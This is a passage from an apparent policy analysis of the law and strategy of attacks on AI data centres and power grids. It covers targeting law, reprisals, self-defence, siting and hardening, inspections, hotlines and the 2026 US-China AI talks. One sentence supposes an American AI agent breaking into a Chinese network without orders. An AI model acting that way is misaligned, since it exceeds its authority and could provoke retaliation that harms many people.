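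In Lawfire's *Two distinct reasons striking Iran’s power plants is lawful* (2026), Charles Dunlap, a retired American air force general who teaches law at Duke University, argued that Iran's forces probably use the same grid as civilians and that no commander could practically separate the two supplies. American bases also depend on the civilian grid, so the same argument would make much of that grid a lawful target in a war with China.

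In April, President Trump threatened to destroy every power plant in Iran, and his ambassador to the United Nations defended the threat by pointing to military use of civilian infrastructure. Just Security's *On Ambassador Waltz’s Defense of Potential Law of War Violations* agreed that military use can make a plant a target, but asked what advantage would come from destroying the fifth plant, the tenth or the last. Dunlap argues persuasively that some Iranian plants could qualify as targets, but military use of a shared grid does not show which plants qualify and cannot justify attacking all of them.

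### Economic value and data

The United States holds that an object can be a military objective if it sustains the enemy's war effort economically, as oil exports do. Most states and commentators reject this, because nearly every business in a country at war helps to pay for the fighting. An enemy that adopted the American view could argue that AI companies sustain American power through taxes and growth, even if they do no military work. According to an American officer quoted in Just Security, the enemy would still need to show a causal connection to military action.

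The advantage must also be military, so causing economic pain to force a government to negotiate does not count. But in one precedent, a claims commission judging Ethiopia's bombing of a new Eritrean power station reasoned that few military advantages are more evident than effective pressure to end a war. The July primer argues that this blurred the rule, because that reasoning would let an attacker justify hitting almost anything of value.

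Lawyers also disagree about whether data is an "object". If it is, the loss of civilian data counts as damage to a civilian object; otherwise, only the damaged equipment and any resulting physical harm count. Amazon's customers in Bahrain permanently lost data, so the answer could greatly change the legal assessment of such a strike. It matters less for deciding whether the building can be targeted, because a building is certainly an object and storing military intelligence there can make it a military objective.

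### Harm to civilians

An attack on a military objective is still illegal if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. This is what proportionality means in the law on attacks. The test does not compare the attack with what the enemy did before, so a side that destroys exactly as many chips as it lost can still violate it.

If the military and civilian parts of a building cannot be attacked separately, the United States and Israel treat the whole building as a single target and leave damage to its civilian parts out of the proportionality assessment, while the ICRC includes that damage. The American view therefore gives less protection than the ICRC's to American companies that mix military and civilian work in one data hall.

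Both approaches count people the attack kills or injures, including a data centre's night shift. They also count foreseeable indirect harm, such as the death of a patient whose hospital loses its computer systems, but not inconvenience. Klonowska and Schmitt write that people in Dubai who could not reach their bank accounts would count only if this led to physical harm, such as severe hunger. Backups also affect the calculation, because an attacker who destroys one of several copies of military data gains little and can justify less civilian harm.

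For power stations, the main dispute is over how much of the later harm an attacker must consider. The Pentagon's law of war manual includes the deaths of patients soon after a hospital loses power, but excludes "remote harms". The ICRC expects attackers to consider reverberating effects, the harm an attack causes indirectly. Much of the harm from a long power cut comes later, through cold, untreated water and failing hospitals, so the narrower American approach could make an attack look far less harmful than it would be.

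Attackers must also take all feasible precautions. They have to check what the target is, choose weapons and timing that reduce the danger to civilians, and warn them where circumstances permit. If two targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one whose destruction endangers civilians less. Klonowska and Schmitt suggest that a cyberattack on the military's access to a data centre might achieve enough to make bombing the building unlawful.

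Defenders also have legal duties. Moffet and Travers (2026) argue in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that states should physically separate military data centres from civilian ones, just as they should keep munitions factories out of residential areas. South Korea has a dedicated defence data centre, and Microsoft reserves some of its cloud regions for the Pentagon. The law requires only what is feasible, and Israel has argued that commercial clouds offer capabilities it could not get from state-owned sites. Separation also makes it easier for an enemy to tell which buildings are military.

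### Lawyers on the strikes of 2026

*In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports Iran's legal claim that the Amazon sites supported "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". Moffet and Travers call the attacks likely war crimes because no public information supports that claim. They add that bombing a data centre that serves both civilians and the military may still be indiscriminate.

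Other lawyers are more cautious. Klonowska and Schmitt conclude that the strikes were illegal if the sites had no present or planned military use, but that the public evidence does not allow a definite verdict. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) also says that a data centre can qualify as a target but that the public record does not show these strikes were lawful. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), agrees that a site serving both military and civilian users may be a legitimate target. Kalpouzos goes further in one respect, since he considers any centre that supports the Pentagon's joint cloud contract targetable.

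Moffet and Travers are probably too strict about sites with both military and civilian uses, since the prevailing view is that military use can make a whole building a lawful target. Their point about evidence is stronger, because the law requires an attacker to establish a site's military role before attacking it, and Iranian state television said that Iran attacked the sites to identify that role.

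Moffet and Travers found too little information to judge the American and Israeli strikes on data centres in Tehran. The later strike on Bank Sepah has a clearer military connection. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* reports that the site held salary data for the Revolutionary Guard and the army. A defender of the strike could say that unpaid soldiers may stop fighting. A critic could reply that this only restates the argument about economic support, and that the bank also served civilians.

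### The conditions for a reprisal

Moir's *Reappraising Reprisals against Enemy Civilians in Customary International Humanitarian Law* lists seven conditions that customary law sets for a wartime reprisal. The enemy must have broken the law of war first, and the reprisal must aim to make it comply. The state must give reasonable notice and announce the act as a reprisal. It must first have tried other remedies. The reprisal must be proportionate to the violation, be decided at government level, and stop once the enemy complies. The July primer adds that only the victim state may take a reprisal, and only against the state responsible.

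Suppose China unlawfully bombs a civilian AI campus in Ohio, and the United States bombs a civilian campus in China the next day. The American attack would also be illegal, because the United States would have given no warning and tried nothing else first. If the Chinese campus were a military objective, the United States could attack it, subject to the usual limits, whether or not China had bombed Ohio. An identical reply makes proportion easier to show, but the other conditions for a lawful reprisal still apply.

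The table applies the conditions to Iran's announced attacks on Amazon and Oracle, and to a threat by Trump quoted in the July primer. He said the United States would destroy a bridge or a power plant whenever Iran fired at a ship in the Strait of Hormuz.

| Condition | Iran, April 2026 | Trump's threat, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier violation | Doubtful for the Basij commander, who was probably a lawful target; plausible for Kharrazi | Yes, if Iran fires at civilian ships |
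| Aim of making the enemy comply | Claimed | Implied |
| Notice | Yes | Yes |
| Last resort | Not shown | Not shown |
| Proportion | Hard to judge | Doubtful, since a shot that missed would count |
| Government decision | Unclear; the Guard announced it | Yes |
| End once the enemy complies | Implied | Implied |
| Victim acts against the state responsible | No; the sites were in Bahrain and the UAE | No; the United States was not the victim |

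Dunlap argued in March that attacking Iran's power plants could be a lawful reprisal, because Iran was attacking neutral ships, Trump had warned it and diplomacy was failing. Trump's demand then, that Iran reopen the strait, was at least connected to the violation. By April he was demanding that Iran accept a deal to end the war. Just Security replied that a reprisal may be used only to press an enemy to obey the law of war, not to win concessions.

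### Who may still take reprisals

Additional Protocol I bans reprisals against civilians, civilian objects, drinking-water supplies and nuclear power stations, among other things. Moir counts 174 parties to it, including Russia and Ukraine, so neither country can justify an attack on a civilian power station as a reprisal, whatever the other has done. The treaty applies only between states that have joined it, so it would not govern a war between China, which is a party, and the United States, which is not.

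The United States objects to these bans. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, said in 1987 that giving up reprisals would remove a significant deterrent that protects civilians on all sides. The United States does accept the bans in treaties it has joined, such as those that protect prisoners of war and the wounded. Iran is not bound by the Protocol's ban either, but it has not taken a consistent position. Straight Arrow News' *War crime or strategy?* reports that Iran's UN ambassador called deliberate attacks on power plants a war crime, while Iran was threatening to attack such plants across the Gulf.

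Britain joined the Protocol but reserved a right to take reprisals against civilian objects after a formal warning and a decision at the highest level. Britain also stated that the Protocol's new rules do not regulate nuclear weapons, according to the text in the treaty collection of WIPO, a UN agency. Germany, Italy and Egypt declared that they would answer serious violations by any means international law permits.

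In the Lieber Institute's *Reprisals Against Enemy Civilians, the Object and Purpose of Additional Protocol I* (2024), Moir argues that Britain's reservation on reprisals is invalid because it conflicts with the treaty's purpose of protecting civilians, even though no state has objected to the reservation. He also thinks customary law probably now bans reprisals against enemy civilians, but that Britain and the United States have opposed such a ban consistently enough to be exempt. That exemption would let these two nuclear powers keep an option that most of the world has given up.

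### When an attack permits self-defence

A state attacked in peacetime needs a legal basis for using force in response. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans force between states, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs. States must also refrain from "acts of reprisal involving the use of force" under a 1970 UN resolution quoted by vLex. A government that bombed a foreign data centre to punish peacetime sabotage would therefore break the law. To claim self-defence, it would have to show that it needed force to stop the attack or prevent another, and it could use only as much as that required.

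The International Court of Justice held in Nicaragua v. United States (1986) that only the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects, are armed attacks. The United States claims a right of self-defence against any illegal use of force. A missile strike that destroyed an AI campus would meet either standard. A cyberattack would probably meet the court's standard if it killed people or wrecked a great deal of equipment, but spying would not.

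The difficult cases lie in between, such as a cyberattack that halts a training run for a month without damaging a chip. France said in 2019 that considerable economic damage could be enough for a cyberattack to count as an armed attack. Experts may disagree even when the damage is physical. The Stuxnet malware destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but the Tallinn Manual, an unofficial guide to the law on cyber operations, reports that only some of its experts considered this an armed attack.

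A fire set by hired criminals might be too small to count as an armed attack, and the victim would have to prove that a state was behind it. In 2003 the International Court of Justice rejected an American claim that destroying Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988 was self-defence, partly because the United States had not proved that Iran was responsible for the earlier attacks on ships. An intelligence estimate that a state was 80% likely to be responsible might not satisfy such a court either. A victim without enough proof, or whose loss was too small, could still impose sanctions or expel diplomats.

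### Striking a rival's project first

Many governments accept that a state may use force in self-defence before it is struck. The usual standard comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The threat from an AI project that might produce a dangerous system in a year does not meet this standard.

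A frightened rival could argue that it would have no later chance to act. Some British and American officials have said that judging whether an attack is imminent should include considering whether this is the last chance to prevent it. But their argument assumes that someone is preparing an attack. A company training a model may have no such plan, and its government may not have decided how to use the model. Hendrycks and Khoja regard a bid for total dominance as aggression in itself, but the UN Charter forbids force and threats of force, not gaining a large lead in technology.

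The closest precedents concern nuclear reactors. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor in 2007 drew far less protest, so governments may tolerate some preventive strikes without calling them lawful. The United States and Israel claimed self-defence for their attack on Iran in February 2026, but Just Security's *Expert Q&A* concludes that it violated the UN Charter. The Security Council could hardly punish a Chinese or American strike on an AI project, because both countries have a veto.

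### Nuclear power stations

Article 56 of the Protocol forbids attacks on nuclear power stations, even when they are military objectives, if the attack could release radiation and cause severe civilian losses. A station loses this protection only if its electricity directly helps the enemy's military operations, does so regularly and to a significant degree, and nothing short of an attack could realistically stop it. A similar rule protects nearby military objectives, so between parties to the treaty it could shield a military data centre beside a reactor. American data centre campuses next to reactors would not benefit, because the United States has not joined the treaty.

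States that have not joined the Protocol must follow a weaker customary rule, which requires "particular care" to avoid a release. Britain also reserved the right to attack stations that may contribute to an enemy's war effort, with due precautions and high-level approval. Dunlap suggests that an attacker could cut a nuclear plant's connection to the grid, which would stop it from supplying electricity without breaching the reactor. That would be safer than hitting the reactor, but not as safe as he implies, because the fuel still needs cooling after the plant shuts down.

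If Iran's unfinished Darkhovin nuclear plant held no nuclear fuel, there was little radiation to release. But it produced no electricity, so it contributed nothing to current military action. To attack it lawfully, an attacker would need good evidence that Iran's armed forces were going to rely on it.

### The warrants over Ukraine's grid

In March 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Sergei Kobylash, who had commanded Russia's long-range bombers, and Viktor Sokolov, who had commanded its Black Sea Fleet. In June it issued warrants for Sergei Shoigu, who had been defence minister, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff. All four warrants concern the attacks on Ukraine's power stations and substations between October 2022 and March 2023.

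The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes were aimed at civilian objects. They added that even if some of the sites were military objectives, as they may have been, the expected harm to civilians would have been clearly excessive. Proof that a substation served the enemy's army would therefore not be a complete defence. The men also face a charge of crimes against humanity. However, a warrant needs much less proof than a conviction, the court does not try people in their absence, and Russia does not recognise the court's authority.

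The court had jurisdiction because Ukraine had accepted it. The United States, China, Iran, Bahrain and the UAE are not members, so the court could not normally try anyone for Iran's attacks on Amazon or for a Chinese attack on an American campus. The Security Council could refer such a case to it, but the United States, China and Russia could each veto the referral.

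## Ways to keep an exchange limited

Courts are unlikely to restrain an attack on a data centre, because the states most likely to carry one out do not accept the courts' authority. Governments can still try to limit an exchange in advance by choosing where to build data centres, how to protect them, what to threaten and which targets to agree to leave alone. Measures that make an attack less harmful can conflict with those that make it less likely to succeed, because a site that an enemy can disable without killing many people is also a tempting target.

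### Remote sites

During the Cold War, the superpowers put missile silos far from large cities so that an attack on the silos would not destroy the cities too. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend the same "city avoidance" for large AI data centres. A strike would then kill fewer people, and the victim's leaders would face less pressure for revenge. Delaney adds that the sites should also be separate from critical military and civilian infrastructure. Some of the emptiest land in the American interior surrounds nuclear missile silos, and a missile aimed at a data centre there could look like an attack on the silos.

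Data centres used for training are easier to site remotely than those that serve users. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) explains that training can happen almost anywhere, while a model answers faster from a nearby site. Companies already build AI campuses in rural areas for the land and power, so a remote siting policy would often cost them little. Remote siting helps an attacker who wants to stop an AI project, because a strike that kills few people is easier to justify. It would not deter an attacker who wanted to disrupt banks and shops, since the data centres serving those businesses would still be near cities.

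### Data centres abroad

Some AI companies are building data centres outside the United States. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements for large ones in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The Gulf war suggests that Washington may tolerate the loss of such sites more easily than an attack at home, which could keep an exchange smaller.

But training sites abroad would be less safe. Brookings points out that no agreement with a host government can guarantee their physical safety. The host might also use local law to demand data, or use its control of the site as leverage in a dispute. If many sites moved abroad, the United States might have to promise to defend them, as it has come under pressure to defend Taiwan's chip factories.

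American companies also plan sites in Norway and Japan, according to the American Security Project. The United States has treaties to defend both countries, so a missile strike on a data centre in either could bring the United States into a war. The Modern War Institute expects new data-centre hubs to affect defence planning, particularly in the Indo-Pacific. But no legal framework sets out what the American government owes to privately owned AI sites abroad, and neither their owners nor an adversary can be sure how the government would respond to an attack.

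### Separate buildings for military work

If armed forces used their own data centres, an enemy could attack those and spare the buildings that serve banks and hospitals. Civilians and cloud companies would gain most. The armed forces would pay for buildings they could not share, and might lose access to the largest and newest commercial systems.

It is unclear who should arrange the separation. UNIDIR asks whether the duty falls on the state that hosts a data centre, the state that benefits from it or the company that runs it. Governments also may not know how much there is to separate. The Lowy Institute urges Australia to find out which of its defence and intelligence work depends on foreign-owned commercial sites.

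Separating military data centres from civilian ones also conflicts with keeping the military sites secret, because an enemy that cannot tell which buildings are military has less reason to believe that the others are civilian. Australia is building a top-secret cloud at undisclosed locations, and the Lowy Institute warns that hiding the sites does not make them resilient.

### Bunkers and air defence

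Putting a large AI data centre underground would protect it from most conventional missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long as for an ordinary site and could cost several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be difficult, and the owner could hardly enlarge the site later to hold ten times as many chips. If the power capacity of the largest ordinary data centre kept doubling every ten months, it would grow about 28-fold during four extra years of construction, so an underground site might be far too small by the time it opened.

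A bunker also would not stop hackers or disloyal staff, and a rival would have years to attack it before it was finished. Even a rumour of one could cause alarm, because it would suggest that a country was preparing to build superintelligence regardless of other countries' threats.

Cheaper protection includes reinforced walls, drone jammers and air defences. These could defeat a saboteur or a few drones, but Brookings doubts that they would reliably stop repeated swarms of cheap drones or protect the power supply. They help a rich defender against a weak attacker, but make much less difference against China or Russia.

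### Copies and spare capacity

An attacker gains less from destroying a data centre if its work can continue elsewhere. Backing up stored data is fairly cheap, because a copy needs only disks in another region. Spare computing capacity is far more expensive. The American Security Project describes the most resilient design as a complete duplicate, including the AI chips. By Epoch AI's estimate, duplicating a one-gigawatt campus would cost another $44 billion. The American Security Project puts available data-centre capacity at only about 1%, and calls for at least $500 billion more investment in AI computing by 2030 than currently projected.

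Companies are unlikely to leave so many chips idle. A more realistic plan would specify in advance which work stops after an attack, so that hospitals and emergency services could take over capacity from less urgent users.

The law can also make it harder to move data abroad. In *When data centres become targets*, Jabbour describes a UAE insurance platform that needed a regulator's approval to move its work abroad after the March attacks, because local rules required it to keep insurance data in the country. He suggests that governments allow temporary transfers in an emergency. Some countries go further and set up "data embassies", sites abroad that hold government data under the home country's legal control. Estonia has one in Luxembourg. The article *Data embassies* argues that Saudi Arabia's planned version would not make the country independent of American companies, because it would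 still run on American chips, cloud platforms and software.

Redundancy may alarm a rival when it lets a company spread the training of an advanced AI over many sites, though it threatens no one when it protects banking records.

### Red lines and threats

A government can also try to prevent an attack by announcing how it would respond. CSIS, a Washington think tank, has published a proposal for the United States to declare that an attack on the assets of critical American companies is an attack on the country itself. The declaration would not name the companies. This avoids showing an enemy which companies it could attack more safely, but it could also leave the enemy unsure whether a particular site was covered.

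Such a policy would favour companies with sites in dangerous places, since taxpayers would pay much of the cost of defending those sites and soldiers would take much of the risk. It would also be hard to carry out consistently. The United States did not publicly treat the damage to Amazon's Gulf sites as a reason for its strikes on Iran. If it had declared this policy beforehand, it would have had to retaliate for that damage or show that the threat was empty.

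Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to explain their escalation ladders to each other, so that neither mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. This would take little effort, but a government that publishes its ladder also tells its rival how much the rival can do before the response gets harsher. Vague thresholds can also deter. Delaney cites NATO, which has never specified what a Russian aircraft or drone would have to do before a member shot it down.

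### Inspections

A state that could inspect its rival's data centres would be less likely to attack over a false rumour. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, which could show that a site only runs ordinary AI services. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to check for military preparations. Such arrangements are fragile, as the United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021.

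Inspecting an AI project is harder than photographing a missile base, because the inspector has to learn what the chips are doing without learning how to copy the project. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could examine the code on site and report only whether it followed the agreed limits, though they call the idea speculative. Both sides would have to trust the inspecting AI, and inspectors would still learn the layout of buildings that their government might later want to bomb.

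Hidden sites are another problem. The sites Epoch AI tracks, partly from satellite images, held only about a quarter of the world's AI compute in March 2026, although Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellites can easily find undeclared data centres. Intelligence agencies can find more than Epoch AI does, and the largest training sites are the easiest to find. Inspections would let the country that is behind learn more about its rival's methods, and would give the leader some protection from an attack based on a mistake.

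### Should data centres be easy to disable?

Delaney gives two lists of policies, one for people who think mutual sabotage is safer than an American race to superintelligence and one for people who prefer the race. Several of the policies are incompatible.

| Subject | If mutual sabotage is preferable | If an American race is preferable |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Remote, with little else nearby | Hardened, with preparations to spread training over many sites |
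| Response to attack | Keep cyber defences below the highest level, so that rivals can watch and sabotage projects | Commit to severe retaliation |
| China's beliefs | Make it more worried about a race | Convince it that the United States will not use its lead to crush it |

The argument for leaving data centres easy to attack is that a frightened rival will use the mildest method that works. If China could stop an American project with a cyberattack, it would not need missiles, and there might be no deaths. A threat to carry out an easy attack is also more believable than a threat to start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers agreed to restrict their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other's retaliation. They propose similar understandings not to fortify data centres.

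Hardening data centres might lead a rival to choose heavier weapons, because a bunker that could survive conventional missiles would make the nuclear options on Delaney's list of possible attacks relatively more useful.

One argument for strong protection is that not only China but also Iran, criminals and activists can attack a weak site. Hackers who can sabotage a model can often steal it too, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want to keep advanced models away from terrorists. They would need security that stops a terrorist group but not a foreign intelligence service, which is hard to achieve and maintain. American forces also use commercial AI, so a site that is easy to sabotage in peacetime would also be an easy target in a war over Taiwan.

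Strong protection might also prevent an attack. A rival that expects its attack to fail may negotiate, speed up its own project or do nothing. Few governments would choose a nuclear attack just because a cyberattack had become harder.

Hardening a target reduces nuclear risk only if it lowers the chance of an attack by a larger factor than it raises the chance that an attack leads to nuclear use. Nobody has good estimates of either factor, but invented figures can illustrate the comparison. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a rival attacks an easy target and a 5% chance that such an attack leads to nuclear use, which makes the overall nuclear risk 2%. If hardening cuts the chance of an attack to 10% but raises the chance of nuclear use after one to 25%, the overall risk rises to 2.5%. If the chance of nuclear use after an attack rises only to 15%, the overall risk falls to 1.5%.

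Whether a site should be protected probably depends on who might attack it. Protection against drones, arsonists and ordinary hackers has little downside, because these attackers have no heavier weapons to turn to. The argument for staying vulnerable is strongest for the few sites where a nuclear-armed rival might expect superintelligence to appear. Even at those sites, vulnerability would help only if both countries accepted it and China believed that the United States was not secretly training its AI elsewhere. Delaney recommends research on verification whichever list a reader prefers.

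### The India–Pakistan agreement

States could instead promise not to attack certain targets. India and Pakistan have had such an agreement since 1988, when Pakistan feared that India might bomb its uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. Each promised not to damage the other's nuclear installations or help anyone else do so. The agreement covers reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores of nuclear fuel and other radioactive material. On 1 January every year, each government gives the other a list of its sites with their latitude and longitude.

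The lists of nuclear sites that India and Pakistan exchange are secret, and there are no inspections. After the first exchange in 1992, each side reportedly suspected the other of leaving out an enrichment plant. They still kept exchanging lists, including after the Kargil war of 1999 and the air strikes of 2019.

The agreement faced its hardest test when India and Pakistan fought in May 2025. Two weeks before the fighting, India suspended the treaty that governs the two countries' shared rivers, but not the nuclear agreement. It then bombed Pakistani air bases, including one near hills where many analysts think Pakistan has stored nuclear weapons. India denied rumours that it had hit the hills, and the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no release of radiation in Pakistan. Pakistan accused India of damaging part of a hydroelectric project, but the agreement does not cover such projects.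 The two governments exchanged lists again on 1 January 2026.

This record is encouraging, but it does not prove the agreement prevented an attack. Both countries already had strong reasons to leave nuclear sites alone, since radiation could drift across the border and an attack might bring nuclear retaliation. The agreement gives them an easy way to confirm this restraint every year, even when they agree on little else.

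### The UN norm on critical infrastructure

A broader promise covers cyberattacks. In 2015, experts from twenty countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed that states should not conduct cyber operations that break international law and intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure or stop it serving the public. The UN General Assembly endorsed their report on 23 December, the same day that Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine.

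The norm is voluntary and has no inspectors or penalties. All UN members endorsed it again in 2021, although its record had not improved. It also does not cover intrusions that damage nothing, such as Volt Typhoon's in the United States. The Wall Street Journal, cited by the American Security Project, reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials at a secret meeting had acknowledged a role in such hacks. The United States has reportedly placed code in Russia's power grid.

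The norm still gives victims a standard to cite when they accuse an attacker, and cyberattacks that cause long blackouts remain rare. But states may be holding back for other reasons, such as fear of retaliation or a wish to save their access to networks for a war. Each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical. If the United States formally designated data centres as critical, it would have a clearer basis for invoking the norm after a cyberattack on one.

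### A list of protected data centres

The United States and China could try to copy the India–Pakistan agreement by exchanging lists of data centres that neither would attack. Such lists suit nuclear reactors better, because reactors are hard to hide and keep the same function for decades. A data centre can switch from processing hospital records to processing military intelligence within hours, with no change visible by satellite.

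The two sides could list only civilian sites as protected and forbid military work in them. Each side would then need a way to check the other's computing. Without one, a government could hide military work in a protected building, or an attacker could bomb a protected building and claim to have found military work there. An unlisted civilian site might also look like a permitted target.

The other solution is to protect every listed site regardless of its use, as India and Pakistan do. Hidden military work would then not break the agreement. But each side would be promising not to attack buildings that might be helping the enemy find its ships, and neither would be likely to keep that promise for long in a war over Taiwan. The list would be more useful in peacetime, when the main danger is sabotage of an AI project.

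Even on equal terms, a complete ban would protect far more American hardware than Chinese, because the United States has about seven times as much AI compute. China would probably want something in return, such as limits on American AI development. The refinery truce proposed for Russia and Ukraine would also have had unequal effects.

A shorter list of off-limits sites might last longer. It could cover data centres beside nuclear reactors and those that mainly serve hospitals or emergency services, where an attack would do the most harm to civilians for the least military gain. It would leave out the largest AI campuses, which a rival would most want to attack.

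### Hotlines

A hotline lets one government warn another about an accident or explain an action that might look like an attack. It costs far less than a bunker. Washington and Moscow set up their first in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1987 they agreed to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange notices about missile launches and arms control. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) describes these centres, which work around the clock, as a common model for an AI channel. Russia used the centres to warn the United States before it launched the Oreshnik missile in 2024.

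A hotline is most useful when a state wants to admit something, such as that its malware has spread by accident or that one of its missiles has gone off course. It is less useful for denials, because if Washington asked whether China had caused a blackout in Virginia, China would say no whether or not it was responsible.

A crisis call can help limit an exchange only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. China has tended to treat military contacts as a sign of good relations and to suspend them during disputes, when they would be most useful.

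### The US–China talks of 2026

In September 2026, after President Xi visited Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials had announced plans for the channel before the leaders met. The two governments published nearly identical wording, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

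*China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the first round of the AI dialogue had already taken place that month as part of trade talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the main American spokesman for the dialogue, said that either side should be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models. This could help if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network without orders, since Washington could explain before Beijing retaliated. The announced channel is for AI incidents, not specifically for attacks on data centres.

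EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither the US nor China has said who will staff the channel, which incidents they must report or what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that without shared criteria one side could still mistake a technical fault for an attack. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, outside experts have suggested going further, including by placing nuclear systems off limits and requiring human control over major cyberattacks.

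Another result of the September summit may matter more for limiting an exchange of strikes. China's foreign ministry said China and the United States would sign a memorandum on preventing military crises between them and communicating during them, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The one-page Chinese statement gave few details.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That goes beyond President Biden and Xi's 2024 statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that the agreement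 was not in any written statement released after the talks.

If both countries kept to this understanding, a person rather than a computer would have to decide whether to launch a missile in reply to a suspected attack, which would leave time for doubt. The understanding would not stop that person from ordering a strike on a data centre, and Bessent described no way to check whether either side complied.

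### American protection at home

The United States has done less than some of its allies to define who protects data centres. Britain designated them as critical national infrastructure in 2024, and the European Union imposes security duties on cloud and data-centre companies, as Jabbour notes. In June 2026 the American Security Project was still urging Washington to make AI data centres the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector. That would put the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, in charge of coordinating their protection and give the government a basis for requiring owners to report attacks, but it would not provide air defences.

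The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 called for high-security standards for data centres that do military and intelligence work, but the government had not produced them by June 2026. Congress also ordered the Pentagon to study how to deter cyberattacks on defence data systems and the infrastructure that supports them. The study is due in December 2026, and its mandate does not mention missiles or drones.
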